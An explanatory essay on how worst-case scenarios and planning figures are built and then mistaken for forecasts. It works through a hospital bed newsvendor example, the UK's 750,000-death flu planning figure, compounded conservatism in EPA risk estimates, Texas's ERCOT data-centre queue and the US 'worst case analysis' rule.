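# How speculative scenario figures become official planning inputs

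## Forecasts, scenarios and planning figures

Governments, companies and other large organisations base many decisions on numbers about the future, such as how many patients a pandemic will put in hospital, how far the sea will rise in a century, or how many jobs a new technology will remove. Some of these numbers are predictions, but many are not. Planners often start from a worst case, one researcher's estimate, or a calculation that holds only if its assumptions do, and they often have good reason to. For example, the UK's pandemic planning figure and RCP8.5, a climate pathway with very high greenhouse gas emissions, were both deliberately set high. Officials have recently begun to plan on scenarios about artificial intelligence as well. Problems start when someone with a different decision to make treats such a number as a prediction.

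### The terms, with one example

Suppose a regional health service must decide in spring how many hospital beds to have ready for the winter. Its analysts expect demand to peak at about 1,000 beds, with a standard deviation of 300. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the peak will be between 700 and 1,300. This decision can involve several kinds of number.

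| Term | Meaning | In the bed example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability | Demand will peak at about 1,000 beds, with a two-in-three chance of 700 to 1,300 |
| Projection | What follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will | If flu spreads as fast as it did two winters ago, demand will peak at 1,250 |
| Scenario | A coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability | A cold snap, a flu wave and a nurses' strike arrive in the same fortnight |
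| Baseline | The future against which planners compare a policy's effects; readers often take it for the expected one | 1,000 beds under the present vaccination policy, as a yardstick for what a wider programme would save |
| Reasonable worst case | In UK usage, the worst plausible form of a risk once planners set highly unlikely variants aside | 1,600 beds in a severe flu season |
| Stress test | A calculation of how an institution would fare under a severe assumed shock | Demand stays at 2,000 for six weeks: which wards run out of staff, and when? |
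| Planning figure | The number an organisation agrees to prepare for, whatever it thinks most likely | The service orders 1,384 beds |

Unlike a projection or a stress test, a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection can be faultless and never come true, because its author vouches only for the steps from the assumptions to the result, not for the assumptions. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines assumptions in its cost-estimating guidance as judgements that an analyst takes as true without positive proof. Stress-test designers pick a shock severe enough to find the weak points, so the size of the shock doesn't indicate how likely it is.

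Scenarios can enter official analysis with no probability attached. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) quotes the then-current version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions to US agencies on cost-benefit analysis. Where the science was too unsettled, the circular allowed agencies to present separate scenarios without estimating their relative likelihood, along with any information that might help a reader judge which was most likely. Farber objects that the circular gave agencies almost no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or use the results.

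The term "reasonable worst case" is easily mistaken for a forecast of something bad. British officials use it in the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) argues that effective planning must look beyond the most likely outcome, and that leaving out the extremes keeps preparations proportionate. The Cabinet Office's online register and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) both state that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

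Official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published required departments to specify a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, so that officials could compare floods, cyber attacks and epidemics on one grid. The grid has a separate axis for likelihood, with five bands from below 0.2% to above 25%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two for malicious acts. Quoting only the impact, such as half the population ill in the pandemic entry, therefore omits half of the assessment. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, a trade-press commentary, adds the objection that somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable. That seems fair, since the cost of preparing can influence the decision without anyone recording it.

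### Why the planning figure often exceeds the forecast

A health service that expects to need 1,000 beds should order 1,000 only if an empty bed is exactly as bad as a missing one.

Let u be the cost of each bed that the service turns out to lack, and o the cost of each bed that it turns out not to need. Now consider one more bed on top of an order of q. If demand exceeds q, the extra bed saves u. If demand does not exceed q, the bed stands empty and costs o. The extra bed is worth ordering as long as

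u × P(demand > q) > o × P(demand ≤ q)

and the service should stop where the two sides become equal. Since the two probabilities add up to one, that happens where

P(demand ≤ q) = u / (u + o).

The best order is therefore the u/(u + o) quantile of demand, which is the quantity that demand has probability u/(u + o) of not exceeding. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) credits the underlying result to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer.

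With a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 300, the formula gives these orders:

| Cost of a missing bed : cost of a surplus bed | Quantile of demand | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 33rd percentile | about 871 |
| 1 : 1 | 50th percentile | 1,000 |
| 9 : 1 | 90th percentile | about 1,384 |
| 99 : 1 | 99th percentile | about 1,698 |

The forecast is the same in every row. Only the costs differ, and they move the order by more than 800 beds.

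An order of 1,384 beds leaves on average about 399 empty at the peak and about 14 patients without one. An order of 1,000 leaves on average about 120 beds empty and 120 patients without one. If an empty bed counts as one unit of loss and a missing bed as nine, the average loss is about 526 units for the larger order and about 1,197 for the smaller one. An auditor who finds some 400 empty beds in an ordinary winter therefore doesn't have evidence that the larger order was a mistake.

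Greater uncertainty also raises the planning figure. If better data cut the standard deviation from 300 to 150, the best order at 9 to 1 falls from 1,384 to about 1,192, even though the expected peak is unchanged. A planning figure can therefore drop by a lot without any new evidence that the winter will be mild.

Public health researchers use the same rule in a slightly different form. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner who pays C for each unit of a resource and suffers a loss L for each unit of unmet need. The best purchase is the 1 − C/L quantile. This agrees with the bed formula, because an unused unit wastes C, while a missing unit causes a net loss of L − C after subtracting the money the planner did not spend. If a bed costs 1 and each unmet need causes a loss of 10, both formulas give the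 90th percentile.

The same algebra can put the planning figure below the forecast. *A discrete event simulation approach for reserving capacity for emergency patients* studied a radiology department whose managers preferred paying for overtime to leaving scanners idle, so its model set the cost of an idle slot at twice that of an overtime slot. If we ignore the study's cap on overtime, that ratio gives the 33rd percentile, the first row of the table. The result, like 1,384 beds, is a planning figure rather than a forecast.

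The costs are also often choices, not facts that planners can look up. *Data-Driven Models for Capacity Allocation of Inpatient Beds* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2020) models bed allocation at West China Hospital, which has over 4,300 beds and about 6,000 patients waiting for admission. The model splits the free beds between urgent and regular patients, giving each group a weight that combines revenue and fairness. At the best split, the weight on an urgent patient times the chance of running out of urgent beds equals the same product for regular patients. If the hospital's managers change the weights, the best number of urgent beds changes even when the patient records are identical. Many planners lack even a written method. According to *Capacity Planning for Small Hospitals and Departments*, published in 2026, England has had no guidance for 35 years on how to calculate the beds it needs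 for maternity and paediatric care.

The simple formula holds only if losses rise in a straight line, so that the hundredth missing bed does no more harm than the first, and if the order has no effect on demand. Gerding and colleagues explicitly limit their method to resources that meet the second condition. They include beds and ventilators, which serve people who are already ill, and leave out vaccines, which change how many people fall ill. A figure for infections also fails this condition if it leads a government to restrict gatherings, because the restrictions change the number of infections against which people will later judge the figure.

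The formula also needs a probability distribution, and for unprecedented events there may be none that anybody trusts. Farber reviews the alternatives. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which he calls a blunt tool where precaution is expensive. A less extreme version, α-maxmin, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected results, with α as the weight on the worst. The decision-maker sets α according to their own mixture of fear and hope. Like the cost ratio for the beds, α affects the final number but isn't visible in it.

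In his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Schneier objects that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain, which leaves out half of the cost-benefit analysis. He adds that the same reasoning can support any position or its opposite, since a nuclear plant might melt down and a country without one might run short of power. The bed formula bears out his first objection. If planners treat surplus beds as free, o is zero, the quantile becomes 100%, and under a normal distribution no finite number of beds is enough. But the objection does not apply when planners have priced both surplus and shortage. They can order 1,384 beds while thinking that the service will probably need fewer.

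### Why another agency cannot borrow the figure as a forecast

A planning figure depends partly on how bad the organisation that first used it considered a shortage compared with a surplus. If someone copies the number without that information, readers cannot work out what its makers believed. An order of 1,384 beds is right for a service that expects to need 1,000, with a standard deviation of 300, and considers a missing bed nine times as bad as an unused one. It is also right for a service that expects to need 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 165, and considers a missing bed 99 times as bad, and for one that expects to need 1,384 and considers both errors equally bad.

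Suppose a finance ministry wants to estimate the winter wage bill, and an overestimate would be as awkward as an underestimate. Its best figure is 1,000 beds. If it uses 1,384 instead because that is "the official number", its average error rises by roughly 70%, from about 239 beds to about 413. This happens even though neither the health service nor the person who entered the number made a mistake.

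Gneiting shows that the problem extends well beyond planning. He simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price: a statistician who knew the true process and reported the mean, a pessimist who always answered 0.05, and an optimist who always answered 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist won on another common measure. The statistician lost on absolute error because she reported the mean, while the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error. Quoting the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, Gneiting notes that forecasters who are not told which quantity to report may give means, medians or various other quantiles. He recommends that anyone requesting a single number specify in advance either the penalty for error or the quantity they want.

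Gerding and colleagues tested whether accurate US Covid-19 forecasts were also useful for allocating supplies. They used each model's forecast of hospital admissions to divide 15,000 units of a scarce resource among the states, then counted the unmet need that a planner with perfect foresight would have avoided. For 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, the JHUAPL-Bucky model ranked second-best on a standard measure of accuracy but third-worst on allocation, because its forecast would have sent surplus supplies to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan while Florida and California would have run short. The exercise was hypothetical, and the two rankings broadly agreed over 13 weeks, so accuracy still matters. But even an honest probabilistic forecast can be good for one decision and poor for another, and a single planning figure already fitted to one user's costs is less useful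 to anyone else.

### How the doubts drop out

Borrowing a planning figure would do little harm if its costs and spread were always reported with it, but usually they are not. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon attributed this kind of loss to uncertainty absorption, in which people in an organisation pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it.

In the bed example, the analysts have a distribution, a cost ratio and a page of caveats. They send the director a memo recommending 1,384 beds. The director tells the ministry that the region needs 1,384 beds. A ministry official enters 1,384 under "demand" in a national table, next to figures from regions that reported mean demand. Nobody has lied. Each person has simplified the message for the next reader, and an organisation could hardly function otherwise, since a minister cannot read every analyst's appendix.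 But whoever adds up the national table cannot tell which figures include a safety margin, and may well add another.

GAO's guidance for cost estimators asks analysts to document every assumption and brief managers on them, so that managers understand the conditions behind an estimate. Its cautionary example is the US Navy's $115 billion estimate for building 12 Columbia-class submarines, which was too low. The estimate assumed that the first boat would take 12 million labour hours, 17% fewer, adjusted for weight, than the first Virginia-class submarine had needed. GAO found the assumed savings either unsubstantiated or without precedent, though this does not mean the Navy hid anything. The case shows how much money can depend on one assumption, and that a figure given without its conditions can mislead by being too low as well as too high.

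Some numbers had little basis from the start. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Clarke (1999) studied plans for disasters of which the planners had almost no experience, such as reactor meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents", meaning plans that have no real chance of working but serve as symbols of control and order for the organisation and the public. One was the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out lines of command and provided for replacing dead officials, though members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

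Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, sees its main contribution as explaining how such plans turn uncertainty into acceptable risk. Managers liken a rare catastrophe to a familiar emergency. Electrical utilities, for instance, know storms well, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. The comparison gives managers procedures and quantities, which make the plan appear to rest on knowledge. In Clarke's account, these plans result from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups, many of which want to see a plan, and not simply from executives' intent to deceive.

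The evidence is a dozen or so chosen cases, which do not show how common fantasy documents are. Guillén also criticises Clarke for wavering over whether these documents have no effect or do harm by lowering vigilance; Guillén suspects harm. Clarke himself reviews disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so a large number in a plan does not by itself show that the plan is a fantasy document. It is more useful to check whether anybody could act on the number. If the health service publishes a plan for 1,698 beds but has nurses for only 900 and no arrangement for finding more, the figure is there to reassure people.

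### The stages a figure can pass through

A scenario figure can go through five stages on its way into official planning, though not every figure reaches all of them and the order can vary. In construction, someone chooses the assumptions, the spread and the degree of caution, as the analysts did when they chose 9 to 1. In adoption, an organisation with the power to act takes the number as its own, perhaps for a purpose its makers never considered. Caveats are then lost, through uncertainty absorption or because a table has room for only one number per row.

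Next, officials may write the figure of 1,384 beds into a budget, a building standard or a contract, and other people make commitments that depend on it. Revision comes last and is often the hardest stage. By the time better data have halved the spread and brought the best order down to 1,192, the service may have signed for the larger number, and whoever proposes the change has to explain why a region that was said to need 1,384 beds can manage with fewer.

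## How a high figure is built

The order for 1,384 beds came from a single distribution of demand, and the health service added its caution in one step that anybody could check. Planners seldom have a distribution for the whole quantity they need to estimate. They usually have figures for its parts, which they multiply or add. Multiplying several cautious assumptions can produce a result far more extreme than any one of them. When planners add figures, they can count the same thing several times and include things that will never exist, which inflates the total even if nobody meant to be cautious.

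### The 750,000 deaths in the UK's influenza plans

The UK government's *Pandemic flu* guidance put the additional deaths from an influenza pandemic at between 20,000 and 750,000. Two rates in the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) reproduce the upper end. The department planned for up to 50% of the population to fall ill, and for up to 2.5% of those with symptoms to die. For 60 million people,

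60,000,000 × 0.50 × 0.025 = 750,000.

Even the population is a rounded input. The 2011 census counted about 63 million people, which would give roughly 790,000 deaths.

Both rates have some basis in past pandemics. The department drew them from experience and mathematical analysis of 20th-century influenza, which suggested that about half of all people might show symptoms, from mild to severe, in one or more 15-week waves. The 2.5% is the midpoint of the fatality estimate for 1918. The next two pandemics were much less deadly. The last column shows the difference by applying each fatality rate to 30 million sick people.

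| Pandemic | Estimated share of the sick who died | UK deaths if 30 million fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–19 | 2–3% | 600,000–900,000 |
| 1957–58 | 0.1–0.2% | 30,000–60,000 |
| 1968–69 | 0.2–0.4% | 60,000–120,000 |

The estimate for 2009 was lower still, under 0.025%. The total therefore depends mostly on which pandemic the planners use as their model. Halving the number of people who fall ill halves the deaths, but replacing the 1918 fatality rate with the 1968 rate reduces them by more than 80%.

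Using the 1918 pandemic as the upper limit was a judgement. In the scientific summary behind the strategy, the UK government noted that H5N1 bird flu had killed over half of its known human cases, and that a pandemic worse than 1918 might be entirely feasible. The summary also listed the proportions of people who fall ill and who die among the "known unknowns" of any new pandemic, some of which might not be settled until months or years afterwards. The department also chose to leave out the effects of hygiene, antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care. It acknowledged that there was no "right answer" and that experts might disagree about what level was reasonable.

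Combining the two high rates was also a choice. The Department of Health knew of no evidence linking how easily a virus spreads to how severe the illness is. If the two are unrelated, a pandemic that is extreme in both is rarer than one that is extreme in either. The department described the combination as "relatively (but unquantifiably) improbable" and told local planners to aim to cope with a lower figure of 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, possibly within 15 weeks and perhaps half of them in the worst three. Anything more extreme would need national support. The lower range is 28% to 42% of 750,000. An illness rate of 35% and a fatality rate of 1% to 1.5% would produce it exactly, but so would other pairs of rates.

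The strategy's economic illustration uses the same cautious 50% assumption as the death toll. If half of all employees miss an average of 3.5% of a working year, and annual output is £1.6 trillion, the loss is £28 billion. The department called such estimates "necessarily simplistic" and noted that the loss would halve if only a quarter of workers were absent.

### How caution compounds

The department could not quantify the improbability, but the calculation is simple when analysts know the distributions. Suppose a risk is the product of n independent factors, each lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions suit quantities that cannot be negative and that vary by multiples, such as pollutant concentrations. Let the logarithm of every factor have the same standard deviation, σ.

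A cautious analyst sets each factor at its 95th percentile, which lies 1.645σ above the middle of its distribution on the logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the analyst's result lies n × 1.645σ above the middle. But the sum of n independent logarithms has a standard deviation of only σ√n, because high values of some factors usually coincide with low or middling values of others. The result therefore lies

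z = (n × 1.645σ) / (σ√n) = 1.645√n

standard deviations above the middle.

The table gives the consequences. Its last two columns add the assumption that the 95th percentile of each factor is three times its median.

| Factors | z | Percentile of the result | Chance that the truth is higher | Result, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
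| 1 | 1.64 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8th | about 1 in 460 | 27 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | about 1 in 2,000 | 81 | 9 |

An analyst who wants a 1-in-20 figure and sets each of four factors at its 95th percentile gets a 1-in-2,000 figure, which is nine times too large. To reach the 95th percentile of the product, the analyst would need to set each factor at about its 79th percentile.

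The product has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the analyst's result, which multiplies two 95th percentiles. Multiplying the two 1 in 20 chances gives 1 in 400, but that is the chance that both factors exceed their 95th percentiles. The product can also exceed the analyst's result when one factor is slightly below its 95th percentile and the other is well above.

The result's percentile depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, a low value of one never offsets a high value of another, the standard deviation of the sum is nσ, and the result stays at the 95th percentile however many factors there are. With three factors and a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, it lies at about the 98th. The objection to a row of cautious assumptions is therefore weaker if a single cause could make them all true. For example, a cold snap can both fill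 the wards and keep nurses at home, which links two assumptions that look separate on a spreadsheet.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, called the effect "creeping safety" and calculated it for products of lognormal inputs. In the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of it: the percentile at which the calculated result actually falls, and the ratio of that result to the true value at the intended percentile. For the four factors above, the ratio is 9. When all the factors have the same spread, the percentile depends only on the number of factors, while the ratio grows as the spread widens. Cullen also examined five published simulation studies and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less in others.

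The UK's death toll comes from multiplying only two uncertain rates. If the rates were independent and lognormal, and each were at its 95th percentile, the result would be roughly a 1-in-100 outcome, given that a pandemic had begun. Nobody has shown that the rates are independent or that the values used are 95th percentiles, which four pandemics are too few to locate. The share of people who fall ill also isn't lognormal, because it cannot exceed 100%. The formula supports the department's view that the combination is unlikely, but it doesn't establish how unlikely.

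### Cancer risks and the case for cautious inputs

The longest-running argument about compounded caution concerns chemicals. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. EPA analysts often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, more than three times the average. They assumed that the person at greatest risk spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They used animal data from the most sensitive strain and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. They also converted doses from mice to humans by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold.

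Analysts can defend each of these choices on its own. But if a risk is the product of five independent factors and they set each at twice its expected value, they get 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, decision analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and their estimates ranged over a factor of 35,000. No one could tell from the science of the time which combination was best, and under its standard procedure the EPA would have chosen the highest estimate.

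Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the worst consequence was that uneven exaggeration puts risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. If B's true risk is 1, A scores 4 and B scores 10, so a regulator who trusts the scores will restrict the safer chemical. Something similar nearly happened when EPA tightened the limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that the change might increase benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from exposures more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, while the lead estimate counted only harms that researchers had observed near existing exposures. The bias did not matter in this case because the difference was so large. Even the cautious method attributed fewer than four cancers a year to benzene from service stations, while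 cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

They proposed reporting several estimates with probabilities and basing the decision on the average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the cautious figure and nearly twice the most likely one. A regulator who thinks a cancer death is worse than other deaths can then give it more weight in the decision without altering the estimate. The regulator applies that weight once, where other people can see it, as with the cost ratio for hospital beds.

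Correspondents in the Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA* disputed the charge, replying that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had relied on best estimates rather than upper bounds. EPA staff gave the fullest answer on compounding in their 2004 paper *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. They conceded that critics would be right if all the inputs had the same spread and shape, but said that this was rare. In a typical case, the concentration of a chemical might vary a thousandfold while the amount of air people breathe varies by 25% either way, so the concentration mostly determines the result. An assessor who uses the average concentration, and 95th percentiles for everything else, gets a result close to the average.

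When three independent, lognormally distributed factors are multiplied together, setting each at its 95th percentile gives about the 99.8th percentile of the product if their logarithms have equal standard deviations. If one logarithm has ten times the standard deviation of each of the others, the result is about the 97.5th percentile. In its 1992 guidelines, EPA told assessors to use near-maximum values for only one or a few of the most influential inputs and to leave the rest at their averages.

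EPA staff also argued that an average isn't always the less cautious choice. They imagined 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the others 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is about 19.5. (The paper prints 1.947, a misplaced decimal point that understates its own case.)

A related defence appears in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which one member of an expert committee wrote in 1994 on behalf of colleagues who favoured caution. It argues that when uncertainty is very wide, a few enormous possible values pull the mean above the 95th percentile, so multiplying 95th percentiles together becomes less cautious, relative to the mean, with every added factor. This is correct, but for a lognormal quantity it requires a standard deviation equivalent to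 multiplying or dividing by about 27. Estimates of cancer risk at very low doses may be that uncertain, but the proportion of a population that catches influenza is not.

The same appendix compares a regulator to a traveller who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. That is a good reason to leave home early, and Nichols and Zeckhauser could accept it. They would object only if the traveller added ten minutes each for traffic, parking and the queue, and then told someone else that the journey takes that long.

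It is hard to establish whether the estimates were extreme. According to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, every re-evaluation that EPA had proposed by the late 1980s lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. But the re-evaluated substances, which included arsenic and dioxin, may not have been typical, and in 1994 the National Research Council found little evidence that the agency's estimates were markedly above the 95th or 99th percentile. EPA staff admitted that nobody could say where an estimate fell within the plausible range without analyzing its uncertainty in detail.

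### Adding up requests for electricity

Cautious figures inflate a result less when analysts add them than when they multiply them. If no upper bound is more than three times its expected value, the sum of the upper bounds cannot be more than three times the expected total, but the product of four could be 81 times too high. In a study that EPA staff cited, Cogliano added upper bounds for the risks from several carcinogens and found that the sum differed from central estimates of the total by a factor of only 2 to 5.

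A total can also be too high because nobody has checked the claims being added. Suppose developers plan ten data centres, each needing 1 gigawatt (GW) of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. They don't know which utility can connect them soonest, so they submit every project to four utilities. Each utility accurately reports 10 GW of requests, and an official who adds the four reports gets 40 GW. If the developers build only six of the data centres, demand is 6 GW.

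If developers file each project k times and build a share p of them, requests total k/p times actual demand. In this example, that is 4/0.6, or about 6.7. Cancelled projects and duplicate requests need separate corrections. A utility that knows from experience that 60% of projects go ahead might cut its 10 GW to 6 GW. If all four utilities do the same, the official still adds up 24 GW, which is four times actual demand. The right multiplier for each list is 15%, but a utility can't work that out without seeing the other lists.

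Projects may also succeed or fail together. If each of the ten has an independent 60% chance, demand averages 6 GW with a standard deviation of about 1.5 GW. If all ten depend on the same boom, the average is still 6 GW, but demand is either 10 GW or zero, and the standard deviation is 4.9 GW. A cautious planner might then reasonably choose a planning figure above 6 GW, but that still wouldn't justify 40 GW.

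### The queue in Texas

Texas shows how large such a sum can become. The grid operator for most of the state, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), keeps a list of large users seeking a connection. ERCOT (2026) counts a site as large if its peak demand exceeds 75 megawatts (MW), as much as 18,750 homes use at peak hours. The trade publication Latitude Media reported in *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* that the list grew from 63 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. It had reached about 410 GW by late March 2026, according to ERCOT. In *ERCOT Update*, a presentation to state senators, the operator's chief executive put it at about 474 GW as of June, with data centres making up roughly 90% (Vegas, 2026). The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

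Henry's *Large Load Update* reported that 80 projects in an earlier and much shorter version of the queue each sought more than 1 GW. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the six buildings Oracle had delivered at its Abilene campus by September 2026 amount to 618 MW. The data-centre requests in the queue total nearly 700 times that amount.

ERCOT had already included requests in its preliminary forecast of April 2026, which put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record at the time. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reported that large projects accounted for over 250,000 MW of it. That same month, Vegas said the forecast was higher than the growth he expected (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). In June the chair of the state's utility regulator said that "a lot of that load will not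 actually come here." Since officials did not expect the forecast to come true, it would have been more accurate to call it a projection of demand if most applicants built what they had asked for.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the requests are duplicates. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, a short summary in the trade press, describes many as "phantom" loads from technology companies comparing several sites. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, now requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, but not in other states. Kern takes the disclosure rule as a hint about how the queue grew so long.

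ERCOT has begun to reduce the list by demanding evidence. For its first group study of large users, called Batch Zero, a project needed by 10 July 2026 to have an existing technical study and a computer model of how its equipment would behave on the grid. It also had to provide financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. ERCOT planned to check a sample of applicants for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the eventual users. Vegas reported that by late July about 205 GW of projects had met the initial conditions, while 274 GW had no qualifying study and another 20 GW had no model.

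The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT sorted projects further in September, conditionally placing 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluding 302.2 GW. The categories reflect how far a project has progressed rather than how likely it is to be built, since a serious developer can miss a July deadline and a doubtful one can afford the deposit. The two accepted tiers alone total more than twice the grid's record demand.

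The sorting also became political. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. By early November 93% of companies had answered ERCOT's questions, and its reports were due on 10 December.

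The capacity already running is a poor guide to how much of the queue will be built. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker that compiles ERCOT's slides, counted 9.0 GW with approval to draw power in March 2026 and 3.9 GW observed in operation, or 0.9% of the roughly 439 GW in the queue. Many applicants don't plan to open for years, so most of the remaining projects have not yet had a chance to succeed or fail.

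A better check is to compare the figure with what suppliers can deliver. To serve another 250 GW by 2032, Texas would need to add more than 40 GW a year, unless the data centres bring their own power plants. Latitude Media reported that the state added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, which would include solar and wind farms that don't run at full output all the time. Planners can run the same check on computer chips, since a data centre without servers uses very little electricity. The list of proposed power stations totals about 463 GW, nearly as much as the demand queue, but it isn't good evidence that supply will keep up because it also consists of requests.

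### A forecast from 1999

Planners have received inflated estimates of computers' electricity use before. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half of the grid's output within a decade. They multiplied the number of devices by the power each one drew, and estimated that a typical personal computer with its peripherals drew about 1,000 watts. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked each input, replaced several with measured values, and got a total about one-eighth as large.

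Their correction shows that testing an input can sometimes be easy, since in 1999 it took only a power meter and a desktop computer. It doesn't show that today's data-centre forecasts are wrong by a similar factor, because the buildings in Abilene exist and draw power on a scale that no office computer did.

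## How an outside estimate enters official documents and spreads between agencies

An estimate from outside government changes official plans only once an agency puts it in one of its own documents. Occasionally a law requires the agency to include an estimate. More often, officials cite a figure because other respectable documents have cited it, or they take their numbers from a model that many institutions use. In none of these cases does anyone at the agency have to check the estimate first.

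### The American duty to describe the worst case

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project. In 1977 President Carter told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, to write rules for carrying it out, and the council issued them on 29 November 1978. Under one of these rules, 40 CFR 1502.22, an agency could proceed without important information about a project's effects if the research needed to get it would cost too much or was beyond the state of the art. The agency then had to include a "worst case analysis" in its statement and indicate how probable that case was.

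Courts applied the rule literally. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), a law-review note defending the rule, traces the main cases. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Army Corps of Engineers wanted to permit a supertanker port in Galveston Bay, a nursery for 98% of the fish caught by the Texas commercial fleet. The plaintiffs said the Corps should have analysed a tanker losing its whole cargo in the bay. The Corps replied that the law did not require anything so extreme, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the council had intended exactly that. In the same year, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, stopped the Bureau of Land Management from spraying herbicides on Oregon forests. Scientists did not know what level of exposure was safe, so the court required the bureau to write a worst-case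 analysis first.

The American rule set no limit on how unlikely a scenario could be. A tanker could lose all its oil, and it could also do so in a hurricane or at the height of the spawning season. British planners set such highly unlikely variants aside. The council came to think that the rule encouraged endless speculation, and replaced it on 25 April 1986. An agency now had to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the impacts it could reasonably foresee. These still included catastrophes of low probability, provided that the analysis rested on credible evidence rather than pure conjecture.

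A less flattering explanation, according to the note, is that the council dropped the rule because it was too effective. Agencies disliked having to publish that a ski resort might kill half of a herd of 30,000 mule deer, and opponents used such admissions in court. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The council said it had acted on requests from agencies and private parties, and the major environmental groups wanted to keep the rule. But the groups' support doesn't refute the council's complaint that the rule produced speculation, since speculation would also be useful in lawsuits.

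The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst-case analyses after the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its rule in 1986, reasoning that the rule had only codified earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed on 1 May 1989 in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about the Forest Service's permit for a ski resort in Washington State. It held that earlier decisions had required agencies to describe environmental effects even under great uncertainty, but had not required them to do so through a worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality was therefore free to withdraw the requirement.

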